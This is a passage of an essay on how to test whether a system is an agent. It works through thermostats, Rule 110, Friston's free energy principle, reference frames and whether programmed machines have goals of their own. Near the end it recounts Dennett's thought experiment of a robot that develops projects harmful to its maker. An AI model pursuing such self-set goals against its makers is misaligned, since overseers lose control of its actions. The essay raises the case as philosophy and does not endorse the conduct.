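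The objection also applies in reverse. An ideal memristor responds to a voltage with a current equal to that voltage divided by the present resistance. The current changes η, and with it the resistance that will divide the next voltage. If the transformation is "divide by the present resistance", each response changes it, as Class III requires.

The thermostat with two thresholds also changes its rule. When the heater is off, the thermostat turns it on if the temperature is below 19 degrees, and when the heater is on, the thermostat keeps it on unless the temperature is above 21. Each response determines which rule applies to the next reading.

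The psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby noted in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) that many people denied a determinate machine could spontaneously change its own internal organisation, even though the nervous system seemed to be determinate and to do this. By 1962 he was arguing that no machine can be self-organising in the strict sense. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he took a system's organisation to be the rule that leads from its present states to its future ones, and making that rule depend on the state only produces a longer rule.

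*More on self-organisation varieties* quotes a passage giving Ashby's alternative, that a machine can only appear to organise itself, and only when coupled to another machine. The adaptive memristor fits this description well, because the added mechanism adjusts the voltage applied to the memristor, which follows the same law as before.

One way to save the distinction is to specify a timescale. *A* and *b* change much more slowly than η, so over a few seconds they act like fixed parameters. Montévil and Mossio similarly define a constraint relative to a timescale. But a system's class would then depend on the timescale the investigator chose, and Kagan and colleagues want agency to be a feature of the system itself, not of someone's perspective on it.

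### Does it matter that a circuit passes?

Hardly anyone would call the adaptive memristor an agent, but it can belong to Class III without being one, because membership is only a necessary condition for agency. Only a clear case of an agent outside Class III would refute that condition. However, Kagan and colleagues also write that adaptivity can be regarded as a minimal expression of agency, which, if meant literally, would make the circuit a minimal agent.

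The bacterium *E. coli* keeps a record of recent food levels by attaching small chemical groups to its receptors, and these groups also change how sensitive the receptors are. If the groups count as part of the bacterium's rule, it belongs in Class III, but if they count as memory, it belongs in Class II and so is not an agent. If everything that changes counts as state, no system reaches Class III, but if any changing quantity may count as part of the rule, even the thermostat with two thresholds does. The condition is therefore hard to use until somebody explains which changes count as changes to the rule.

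The change also doesn't have to be useful. In the equation for Class III, *G* depends on the system's response but not on the response's effect on the surroundings. The adaptive memristor adjusts itself in the same way wherever its current goes, whereas the causal tests check for changes that depend on the effects of the system's actions.

### When there is no shortcut

Even if all rules are fixed at some level, not all of them allow prediction. A clock that flips between 0 and 1 is easy to predict a billion steps ahead, because an even number of flips returns it to its starting value. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can calculate without tracking its molecules. A process is *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so that predicting it takes essentially as much work as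 running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea and suggested that it explains why human decisions appear free.

*Undecidability* is a stronger limit. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no program can answer every one of them correctly in a finite time. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. Running the program does not always settle this, because a program still running after a year might finish later or run forever.

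Very simple rules can produce such behaviour. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A 0 copies its right-hand neighbour, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1. A row of five cells that starts as 00001 becomes 00011, then 00111, 01101 and 11111. On a long enough row, patterns form that move and collide like particles, and *On the Dynamic Qualitative Behaviour of Universal Computation* (2012) explains that these collisions can carry signals and so perform any computation.

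Matthew Cook proved this. *Impartial games emulating one-dimensional cellular automata and undecidability* (2012) explains that, as a result, no program can determine, for every finite string of data between two patterns that repeat forever, whether a given sequence of 0s and 1s will ever appear.

Predicting even a limited number of steps is probably slow. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), this problem is P-complete, so using many processors in parallel is unlikely to speed it up dramatically.

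### Deciders that cannot predict themselves

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies these results to decisions. Lloyd defines a *decider* as anything that takes in information, processes it and makes a decision. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate how a decider reaches its decisions.

Any general method of predicting how deciders answer yes-or-no problems must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. To see why, suppose a predictor could work out any decider's answer to any problem within the number of steps the decider is allowed. If we number the deciders and the problems, we could build a contrary decider that takes problem *k*, uses the predictor to find how decider *k* would answer it, and gives the opposite answer. The contrary decider has a number too, so when it receives the problem with that number, it has to give the opposite of its own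 answer, which is impossible. If there is no time limit, no general method exists at all.

A particular decision may still be easy to predict. Lloyd recalls studying the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and feeling that anything was possible. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew all along that he would.

He proposes a test with four questions, which a decider asks itself:

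1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate in principle?
3. Can I simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that can truthfully answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd does not claim that the test settles whether this belief is true. He points out that a very simple machine could be wired to give these answers, but we would not have to believe them.

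Lloyd thinks the operating system of a phone or computer seems to meet the criteria. It allocates memory and processing time to itself as well as to other programs, and it has to run its algorithms to determine their decisions. But he adds that this requires extra memory to be available whenever the system needs it.

### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the stronger claim that for every truly autonomous system, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable. Azadi defines a system as autonomous if it has internal states that its immediate input does not fully determine, its own internal logic helps to generate its actions, and it can read from and write to its environment.

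The argument is that an autonomous agent that can achieve arbitrary goals could achieve the goal of imitating a universal computer, using its environment as memory. The agent would therefore be as powerful as a universal computer. Since some questions about universal computers are undecidable, some questions about the agent would be too.

The assumption of "arbitrary goals" already contains most of the conclusion. A bacterium that can find sugar need not be able to imitate a computer. The three conditions alone do not imply this ability, as the thermostat with two thresholds shows. It senses and heats the room, and between 19 and 21 degrees its action depends on its own state. It seems to meet all three conditions, but it cannot perform arbitrary computations. Azadi's proof gives the agent whatever internal rule a universal computer would need, so it shows only that some autonomous systems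 could be universal.

The formula for irreducibility also has a problem. If *P* is a process and *i* its input, Azadi requires that, for some constant *c* and almost all inputs:

*K*(*P*(*i*)|*i*) ≥ running time of *P* on *i* − *c*

*K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. The process's own program does this, so *K* can never be much greater than that program's length. Suppose a program for Rule 110 takes 1,000 bits, and its input is a starting row and a number of steps. *K* is then at most about 1,000 bits, whether the automaton runs for a thousand steps or a billion. By this formula, Rule 110 is not irreducible, and neither is any other deterministic process whose running time can grow without limit. Comparing the running times of different programs would avoid this mistake but would not remove the need for arbitrary goals.

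### Unpredictable without acting

Azadi also presents undecidability as a principled way to distinguish autonomous systems from others. This works only if all autonomous systems have undecidable behaviour and all other systems lack it. Rule 110 is a counterexample to the second condition, because its behaviour is undecidable but it has no goal, and nothing it does can succeed or fail. *More Really is Different* (2008) describes systems that are even less likely to be agents, namely idealised magnetic lattices whose large-scale properties depend on undecidable facts about cellular automata.

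A system's behaviour can also be undecidable because of its surroundings. Suppose a thermostat is in a room that turns cold only if a certain sequence appears in a Rule 110 automaton. No program can determine, for every starting row, whether the heater will ever come on, but the thermostat is no more complex than an ordinary one.

Whether a system's behaviour can be predicted also depends on what is being predicted. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* reports that some sequences can appear only in the starting row of Rule 110, and that another cannot appear after the twelfth step. So some questions about Rule 110's distant future are easy to answer. People are also predictable in some ways, and Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch even though nobody may be able to predict what he will write next.

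However, undecidability requires unlimited time and space. A deterministic system with a finite number of states and no outside influence must eventually repeat a state, after which it cycles forever. Running it until then is enough to answer every question about its future. A Rule 110 automaton on a ring of 10 cells has 1,024 possible states, so it must repeat one within 1,024 steps. With 300 cells there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, which makes this method useless in practice, but the questions are still decidable.

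Azadi's paper includes a proof that questions about finite automata are decidable. If autonomy implies undecidability, then no finite system is autonomous, including a thermostat, a phone or a bacterium with a finite number of relevant states. Someone could avoid this conclusion by arguing that organisms do things no computer could simulate, but that is a separate claim. The same problem applies to Lloyd's operating system, which without extra memory is also a finite automaton, though vastly larger than the thermostat.

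Irreducibility applies more readily to real systems because it concerns how much work prediction takes, not whether prediction is possible. But Rule 110 is also a standard example of a process that seems to have no general shortcut. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), which compares several of these theories, does not infer agency from computational hardness.

### Being the source of one's actions

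Krumm and Müller agree that unpredictability is not enough for free will. They cite the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's objection to Wolfram that a will can appear free without being free. In their own thought experiment, a cook called John sometimes thinks of his late Canadian wife in the morning and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, researchers scan his flat perfectly and start a simulation of it in a locked safe. The simulation might predict the omelette before breakfast or finish only afterwards, but Krumm and Müller argue that its speed makes no difference to whether John chose freely.

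In their view, if every simulation that successfully predicts John's decision must contain something that corresponds to his memory of his wife, then John, understood as a pattern of thoughts and feelings, is the source of the decision wherever it is calculated. They call this *computational sourcehood* and conjecture that most processes have it, because a universal computer can usually reproduce another machine's results only by simulating it step by step.

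They could not prove this, or even find a fully satisfactory way to state it. A universal computer can encrypt most of what it simulates, so there may be no simple way to find the copy inside it. If we allow more complicated ways of reading the computer's state, the reading procedure might perform the simulation itself, and could then "find" a copy of John in a machine that only stores his starting data and counts steps.

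Computational sourcehood is closer to what people mean by acting for oneself than unpredictability is. But if Krumm and Müller are right that it is typical of computational processes, it can't distinguish agents from other programs. A program that calculates tax could be the source of its results in the same way that the cook may be the source of his omelette.

### The thermostat and the wall-follower again

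Kagan and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent, but they are inconsistent about its class. They list classical on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. Perhaps they mean that only the second kind has a gap between its thresholds and therefore a memory. But even a thermostat with a single threshold of 20 degrees does not fit the definition of Class I, because the heater's state shows only whether the room is below 20 degrees, not whether it is at 5 or 19. They conclude that thermostats fall short of Class III, although the one with two thresholds qualifies by their equations.

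Lloyd says that the thermostat fails his test. It has only two states, "too cold" and "OK", so a more capable system can predict it completely, and the thermostat cannot simulate itself.

Neither source discusses the maze robot. If its response depends only on what its sensors detect at that moment, it has no memory and no changing rule, so it does not reach Class III. Its future is also easy to calculate. In a maze of 100 squares, with four possible headings, the robot has 400 combinations of position and heading. If it makes 400 moves without reaching the exit, it must have repeated a combination, and it will keep repeating the same loop forever.

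Other fixed programs, such as one that runs Rule 110, are harder to predict even though their rules never change. A program can also change its rules and still be perfectly predictable, for example if it keeps the wall on its right on weekdays and on its left at weekends.

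## Where an agent ends, and whether that depends on the observer

Rule 110 can make a thermostat's future undecidable, but only through the room around it. This assumes a boundary between the thermostat and the room. Nearly all the tests need such a boundary, and the 1943 scheme gave opposite results depending on whether the heater counted as part of the thermostat or part of the room. Two theories try to derive the boundary from a system's behaviour, so that nobody has to choose it.

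### Screening off the outside

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle defines an agent's boundary as a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside.

Suppose the weather affects the temperature of a hall, and the hall affects the temperature of a bedroom. It is cold outside on half of all nights. The hall matches the weather nine nights in ten, and the bedroom matches the hall nine nights in ten. The bedroom then matches the weather on 82% of nights, so the two share 0.32 bits. But once we know the hall is cold, the bedroom is cold 90% of the time, whatever the weather. The conditional mutual information is zero, and the hall is a Markov blanket between the bedroom and the weather.

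In a larger network, the blanket around a group of variables contains everything that directly influences the group, everything the group directly influences, and anything else that directly influences those affected variables. The staircase lamp shows why the last part is needed. Its two switches are independent, but anyone who can see the lamp can work out the position of one switch from the position of the other. The blanket around one switch must therefore include both the lamp and the other switch.

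Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divides the blanket into sensory and active states, which gives four kinds of state in all. The examples for the cell are his, while those for the thermostat are added here:

| States | What they do | In a cell | In a thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Affect the sensory states | The surroundings | The room |
| Sensory | Affect the internal states, which do not affect them | The membrane | The thermometer |
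| Internal | Affect the active states | The interior | The control circuit |
| Active | Affect the external states, which do not affect them | Filaments beneath the membrane | The heater's switch |

### From a blanket to a belief

Friston then argues that anything with a blanket will seem to draw conclusions about its surroundings. He assumes that the fraction of time the system spends in each state settles to a fixed probability. On average, the system then moves towards more probable states while also circulating among equally probable ones, like a path that winds up a mountain. The blanket prevents external states from directly influencing internal ones, but the internal states still move towards combinations that are probable given what is outside, so the system seems to infer what is there.

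To make this precise, Friston treats each internal state λ as encoding a belief *q* about the external states ψ. If *s* and *a* are the sensory and active states, the *free energy* is:

*F* = −log *p*(*s*, *a*, λ) + *D*[*q*(ψ|λ) ‖ *p*(ψ|*s*, *a*, λ)]

The first term is the *surprise*, which is larger when the system's own state is less probable. The second is the divergence between the encoded belief and the belief Bayes' rule would give, which is zero only when the two agree.

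The hall is cold on half of all nights, so finding it cold carries 1 bit of surprise, leaving out the bedroom's own contribution. Given a cold hall, the probability that it is cold outside is 90% by Bayes' rule. If the state of the bedroom encodes that belief, the free energy is 1 bit. If it encodes a belief of 50%, the free energy is 1.74 bits. A system whose internal states reduce free energy therefore looks as if it is inferring the weather from the hall. It can also act to make surprising states rarer, as an animal does when it keeps its temperature steady. Friston calls this combination *active inference*, and says only that systems will *appear* to engage in it.

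Friston illustrated the idea with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each particle has a position and three chemical variables that fluctuate chaotically, and interacts only with its neighbours. Particles attract each other if their chemistry matches and otherwise repel. Once the soup had settled, he took the eight most interconnected particles as the internal states and calculated their blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane. The chemistry of the eight predicted the movements of some external particles. Five of the 82 external particles were more predictable than any in a control analysis that reversed their movements in time. When Friston stopped the internal or blanket particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, the cluster fell apart.

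These results are weaker evidence of active inference than they seem. Attraction depends on matching chemistry, so one would expect particles that can no longer influence their neighbours' chemistry to drift away. The prediction used internal activity from before a movement and up to 16 seconds after it, so it may partly reflect the effect of outside movements on the cluster. Friston also chose the number eight himself. He acknowledges that a system can have many blankets, since an animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells. He conjectures that the blankets of living things have especially low entropy, but adds that a petrified stone has low entropy too.

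### Does the argument hold?

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) found that the literature uses two different blanket conditions and that neither implies the other. A change to the house example shows how a blanket can hold for influence but not for statistics. Suppose the weather stays the same all week, the hall matches it nine nights in ten, and the bedroom always has the temperature that the hall had the night before. The weather still affects the bedroom only through the hall. If the hall is cold tonight, the probability that it is cold outside is 90%. If the bedroom is also cold, the probability rises to 99%, and if the bedroom is mild, it falls to 50%. Tonight's hall no longer screens off the bedroom from the weather, because the bedroom's temperature shows what the hall's was last night, which is further evidence about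 the weather.

The present senses and movements of a bird that remembers where it hid its food also fail to form a statistical blanket, because its memory carries information about a place it cannot currently see. Including everything the bird has ever sensed might make its internal state independent of its surroundings, given the blanket, but the blanket would then be a history rather than a boundary that exists at a given moment.

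Biehl and colleagues also conclude that three of the six steps in Friston's 2013 argument fail, so it does not establish that internal states appear to solve the problem of Bayesian inference. They exempt later versions, which assign beliefs to the most likely internal state given the state of the blanket instead of to the system's actual internal state, because they regard this as a different proposal. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of the observations are correct but that none undermines the principle. They call the 2013 version an early formulation, so the two sides disagree partly about whether the principle has survived or has been replaced by another with the same name.

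A separate objection is that the principle may cover fewer systems than claimed. Friston claimed in 2013 that his criteria apply to almost all real-world systems that settle down in the required way, and he extended the theory in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the claim on linear systems with weak connections and random disturbances. The required statistics arose only in a very narrow class of these systems, partly because the theory rules out certain circulating flows between variables. That restriction is hard to reconcile with living things, whose chemistry runs in cycles. The result doesn't cover nonlinear systems such as cells, but it counts against the claim that blankets are almost inevitable.

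Defenders have responded by loosening the definition. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work in which the probability of finding a "soft" blanket, one that may let some information through, approaches 1 as systems gain variables. A blanket index measures how far each soft blanket is from blocking information completely. A slightly leaky boundary describes a cell reasonably well, but if nearly every large system has a soft blanket, having one is not evidence of agency.

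Even a perfect blanket need not be a physical boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to treating a modelling tool as if it were such a boundary. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* describes a blanket as a set of variables that we stipulate to mark off a system, whereas *Multiscale integration* identifies a cell's blanket with its outer membrane. The difference matters because a blanket can disappear when only the description changes. If someone records the hall's temperature with a thermometer that is wrong one night in ten, the recorded temperature doesn't screen off the bedroom from the weather, although nothing about the house has changed.

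### Pendulums, candles and stones

Two pendulum clocks hung from the same beam gradually synchronise because each slightly moves the beam. Friston uses them to illustrate how the inside and outside of a blanket can come to match. *Toward an Embodied, Embedded Predictive Processing Account* uses the same example to object that, if synchrony is enough for inference, each clock infers the state of the other, and a principle that covers both clocks and human thought explains little about thought.

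*The Markov blankets of life* proposes a stricter condition for organisms, that they act to reduce expected surprise. A creature that cannot swim keeps away from the riverbank to avoid falling in, whereas a pendulum does nothing comparable. This difference is plausible, but it comes from the creature's anticipation, not its Markov blanket.

Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the gas escaping from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. But organisms also exchange matter with their surroundings, and critics have used both flames and organisms as counterexamples. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes the problem to earlier work considering only static blankets, and allows a blanket to move and change its members. Organisms can then have blankets, but presumably candle flames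 can too.

Some proponents of the free energy principle accept that it applies even to stones. *On Bayesian mechanics* includes them, and concludes that the framework cannot separate living things from non-living ones. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which describes how a ball moves without explaining how to throw one. On this reading, applying to stones is not a flaw in the principle, but it does mean that the principle cannot be a test of agency.

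### Individuals as carriers of information

*The Information Theory of Individuality* uses how well a system's past predicts its future to look for the system's boundary. Krakauer and colleagues propose that individuals are aggregates that carry information forward in time, whether or not they have a membrane. An ant colony can qualify although most of its workers never reproduce. The investigator divides the variables into a system and an environment, scores the division, and tries others.

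Two of the scores are the two versions of informational autonomy. Krakauer and colleagues associate *A*\*, which leaves out the environment, with organisms that have internalised the regularities around them. They associate *A*, which takes the environment into account, with colonies such as microbial mats, which persist through constant interaction with their surroundings. The third score is the transfer entropy from the environment to the system, which is high for something like a vortex driven by a temperature difference.

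In Krakauer and colleagues' worked example, the system and the environment each have two states. Suppose the system copies the environment correctly 98% of the time. If the environment is random, their formulas give an *A*\* of zero. If the environment instead keeps its state 98% of the time, *A*\* rises to 0.7 bits. They interpret this kind of increase as adaptation, but a weathervane in a steady wind would show it too.

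Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with the search for a boundary. Moving a variable from the environment into the system never lowers *A* or *A*\*, so a search for the highest score ends up putting everything inside the system. For example, a second, unconnected clock adds its own 1 bit. They suggest a penalty for each added variable, which would exclude pure noise but would still let in a second clock if the penalty were less than 1 bit.

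*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a different rule for groups of species. A group is an individual if its past predicts its future better than any part's past predicts that part's future, and if adding anything to the group makes the prediction worse. This requires a score that can fall as things are added, such as the share of uncertainty about a system's future that knowing its past removes. A clock scores 1, and a clock with a coin-tosser scores a half. Two clocks together also score 1, no better than either clock alone, so the pair is not an individual.

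Exact copies are also difficult to tell apart. If two clocks always show the same time, no calculation on their states can distinguish them. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, separates copies by disturbing them, since a change to one clock affects its own future and not its twin's. He follows an object through a cellular automaton as a lineage of regions. Each region has to determine the next up to a few bits, and disturbances of earlier regions have to show up in later ones. Without the second requirement, a lineage could leave the object and continue through empty space, because the contents of a simple object are so easy to describe.

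Doubrovinski proves that under the parity rule, in which each cell depends on whether an odd number of its neighbours are on, a square pattern splits into four separate individuals. The result doesn't depend on regions specified in advance or on any measure of distance, but it does depend on which cells count as separately adjustable and on a threshold for how many bits may change at each step. The method identifies individuals, which need not be agents. The four patterns have no goals, and nothing suggests that they act.

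### Four choices behind every verdict

If a boundary always depends on some choice, agency may too. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that it depends on four choices. They start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but split the last into having a goal and adapting behaviour to pursue it. For each of the resulting four properties, they argue that someone has to supply a standard from outside before anyone can tell whether a system has it. A *reference frame* is a set of these standards.

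| Property | What the frame has to specify | Why the result can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What belongs to the system | A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the world |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to include | A causal test can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another |
| Goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
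| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but never changes |

The argument about goals relies on a result from research on inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. All behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, so researchers need another principle, such as preferring simple goals, to rule some goals out. The argument about adaptation resembles the dispute over whether an adaptive circuit changes its rule or only its state. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the question is what it is adaptive to.

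Abel and colleagues expect agency to remain frame-dependent however people refine its definition. They call their argument purely philosophical and give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof.

### Relative, like velocity?

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where an object's velocity depends on the frame used to measure it. A passenger sitting in a train moves at 30 metres per second relative to the ground and at zero relative to the train. This doesn't make velocity subjective, because anyone who uses the same frame gets the same number, and a simple rule converts one frame's numbers into another's. Some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame.

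Agency shares the first of these features, which is why Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism does not make every score a matter of taste. Agency lacks the other two. No rule converts a thermostat's score with the heater outside the boundary into its score with the heater inside, so one has to recalculate it. Abel and colleagues also do not identify anything that stays the same across frames. The ranking of systems might stay the same, for example if the bacterium scored above the stone in every frame that predicts both well, but nobody has shown this.

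Abel and colleagues' four cases also support relativity to different degrees. Choosing a boundary can simply mean saying which object one is talking about. A cat weighs more with its collar on, but its weight still doesn't depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument does not rest on boundaries alone. But Zadeh's point suggests only that "adaptive" is an incomplete description, like "soluble". Salt dissolves in water and not in oil, and both facts are objective. The zero reward shows that behaviour underdetermines the goal, but there can still be a fact about the goal that the available evidence does not settle. Abel and colleagues themselves cite work in which interventions help narrow down the rewards.

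Agency would be subjective if observers could choose freely between frames. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but they also suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain. We would then reject the idea that a rock has the goal of convincing people it is a rock, because that goal adds nothing to what physics predicts. The choice would still depend partly on the observer. Someone who can see a thermostat's wiring would choose a different frame from someone who can see only the weather and the room, but each could explain why the other's choice was reasonable.

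### When a system can count as a reasoner

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor address the narrower question of when an observer may consistently interpret a system's states as beliefs. The observer specifies a model of the hidden world and assigns a belief to each state of the system. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule requires.

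Suppose a thermostat's sensor is wrong one night in ten, and each night is cold or mild at random. The observer can interpret "on" as a 90% belief that tonight is cold, and "off" as a 90% belief that it is mild. This interpretation is consistent because only the latest reading matters.

Now suppose the weather stays the same from one night to the next 90% of the time. A reasoner who began with even odds would be 90% sure it was cold after one cold reading, and 98% sure after a second. The thermostat is "on" both times, so it has no separate states for the two beliefs. The interpretation fails for this model of the world, and no other assignment of beliefs to "on" and "off" would fix it.

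An observer can still choose a model in which the hidden world has no effect on the inputs. Bayes' rule then never changes any belief, so every state of a stone can stand for the same belief. Consistency therefore excludes many interpretations but does not guarantee that the remaining ones are interesting. It also concerns only beliefs. To interpret a system as an agent, an observer must add a goal and check that the system's actions serve it given the system's supposed beliefs, as Biehl and Virgo do in later work on decisions under partial information.

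### An agent with two sets of laws

Some researchers think that approaches of this kind miss what agency is. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, want to explain the difference between an act and something that merely happens through a mechanism inside the system. They object that predicting a system's behavior from its supposed beliefs does not show that the beliefs cause anything. They also point out that models like those of Biehl and Virgo treat agent and environment as two machines of the same kind, each receiving the other's outputs, so the equations do not show which one is the agent.

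One alternative places the important boundary inside the agent, between two levels. The lower level contains physical quantities *x*, such as the strengths of connections between neurons. These determine functions *X* at the higher level, such as what a neural network calculates. If this were the only relation between the levels, *X* would have no influence of its own, because *x* would already account for everything that happened.

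Ohmura and colleagues therefore add a list of instructions, *c*, which specifies equations that the functions should satisfy. The difference between the two sides of an equation is an error, and the lower level adjusts *x* to reduce it. The instructions change according to a law of their own:

*x*′, *v*′, *d*′ = *p*(*x*, *v*, error set by *c* for input *d*)

*c*′, *w*′ = *P*(*c*, *w*)

Here *v*, *d* and *w* are further variables, including the inputs the system uses to test its equations. *P* is the upper level's law, which Ohmura and colleagues identify with the "I" that initiates an act.

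Suppose one function multiplies a number by 3, another adds 2, and the upper level sets an equation requiring the same result in either order. For an input of 5, adding first gives 21 and multiplying first gives 17, so the error is 4. The lower level can remove the error by changing the added number from 2 to 0. Nothing more happens until the upper level sets a new equation, for example that multiplying twice should give the same result as adding once. The results are now 45 and 5, so the error rises to 40 and the lower level starts adjusting again. Ohmura and colleagues take this to be how an act begins without an outside trigger.

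Ohmura and colleagues hold that such a system breaks no physical law, but this is also the model's weakness, because something physical then has to store the instructions. As with the adaptive circuit, a single law describes the whole system once *x* includes that storage, and their own argument then implies that the upper level has no influence beyond the physical one. The two laws are independent only because the model leaves the storage out of the lower level. Their account is meant to find agency in the system itself, but it depends on how someone sorts the system's variables, which is the kind of choice that makes up a reference frame.

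The second equation also has no term for *x*. Ohmura and colleagues say that the "I" changes desires in light of experience, but as the model is written, experience could reach the upper level only through *w*, and no equation makes *w* depend on experience. They concede that it is not yet fully clear how a system would determine meaningful goals internally, or how to intervene on the upper level in a real brain. The model has not been compared with data from a brain or a machine.

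### What happens to the thermostat and the robot

Under Friston's scheme, the thermostat has a blanket of influence in which the thermometer is the sensory state and the switch is the active state. The maze robot also has one, consisting of its sensors and motors. Both results are this report's own derivations. *Mortal Computation* (2023), which builds on the free energy principle, however, groups thermostats with coupled pendulums as things that persist only passively, unlike living systems, which actively maintain themselves.

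Abel and colleagues use a thermostat as their main example and conclude that it is an agent in some frames and not in others. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of keeping it at that temperature. They do not discuss the maze robot, but its fixed rule counts as adaptive if any change of output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

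An ordinary thermostat fails the two-level test because no law inside the device changes its target. A thermostat with a timer comes closer, since the timer changes the target regardless of the temperature. Ohmura and colleagues would object that a target of 20 degrees relies on a scale that other people created, and they require goals to be relations between the system's own functions. But the timer could instead switch between "keep the bedroom as warm as the study" and "keep the bedroom as warm as the hall". The program that keeps the wall on the robot's right on weekdays and on its left at weekends has much the same structure, with a calendar as its upper level, so by the equations alone the calendar would be the robot's "I".

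## Can a programmed machine have goals of its own?

Few people would accept that a calendar is a robot's "I". A common objection is that the programmer decided what the robot does each day, so the goals it pursues are the programmer's. Some biologists and philosophers generalise this objection and hold that no score on a behavioural test could make a programmed machine an agent.

### Goals from outside

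Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, grants that organisms and machines have a good deal in common. Both turn energy into work, and both have parts that operate together towards some end. But, like Kant, he holds that a machine's purpose is extrinsic, while an organism's is intrinsic because its activity maintains it. As an argument about agency, this has three premises:

1. An agent acts towards goals of its own.
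2. A system's goals are its own only if they arise from its need to maintain itself.
3. A programmed machine has no such need, and its goals come from its makers and users.

If all three are true, a high score on most of the tests has no bearing on whether a machine has goals of its own. Assuming that a chess program aims to win may predict its moves extremely well, but this shows only how well the program serves that goal, not whose goal it is. Noble and Noble, in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, similarly separate intelligence from agency. They hold that intelligence can be entirely artificial, as in books and databases, and bear no responsibility, and that AI as people now conceive it poses no threat of becoming a responsible agent.

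The first premise is close to what most people mean by an agent. The second is too narrow as it stands, because an agent's own goal need not help maintain the agent. The neuroscientist Paul Verschure opens *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026) with Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator in occupied Paris. When the resistance network around her collapsed in 1943, her superiors in London offered to get her out. She stayed to keep the last radio link open, and was later shot at Dachau. Her goal was clearly her own, but it did nothing to maintain her. Salmon, which have no ideals, raise the same problem when they swim upriver to spawn and then die.

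Nicholson could reply that a goal only has to belong to a being that maintains itself, whether or not the goal helps it do so. This keeps the premise true, but the argument then depends on what kind of thing has the goal rather than who chose it. A machine that maintained itself could have goals of its own even if an engineer had given it some of them.

The third premise describes the machines people have built so far, not programs in general. Even some existing machines are borderline cases, such as a robot that has to find its charger to keep running.

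### Evolution as a programmer

In a 1987 essay, *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, Dennett argued against the idea that machines get their goals only from their makers. In his thought experiment, a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century plans to hibernate in a capsule. The capsule needs power and protection for four hundred years, so the person first builds a robot to carry it around. The robot will have to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other people's robots, which may cooperate or compete. Since nobody can foresee all this, the person designs it to set subsidiary goals and revise its plans. After a century or two, the robot may have projects that its maker never imagined, including some that harm the maker. The argument from external goals implies that these projects are still not the robot's own.

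Dennett then points out that organisms are in much the same position. On the gene-centred view of evolution that Richard Dawkins popularised, bodies are survival machines for genes, so human purposes derive from natural selection as the robot's derive from the sleeper. If derived goals cannot be a system's own, people have no goals of their own either.

The best answer to Dennett is that the sleeper wanted something and natural selection does not. Some genes just made more copies than others, so the robot has an outside purpose to serve and the organism has none. This difference is real, but whether something is an agent does not depend on whether it had a maker. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to fuse a working thermostat, nobody would have given the thermostat its purpose, yet it would be no more of an agent than one from a factory. The opposite case, an organism that was designed,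 is closer to reality. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a chemically synthesised genome into a bacterial cell, which then grew and divided. If a future team designed every gene of a bacterium that swims, it would still swim towards sugar and starve if it failed to reach any.

Where a goal came from is a separate question from what it does now. An adult whose parents taught her to be honest can be honest for her own reasons. Breeders have shaped dairy cows to give milk, but a cow also looks for food and shade and protects her calf, so she serves the farmer's purpose while pursuing her own.

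This reply refutes the claim that an external origin rules out agency, but it does not show that a thermostat has goals of its own, because a critic can still argue that only things that maintain themselves have anything at stake.

### Uses that nobody listed

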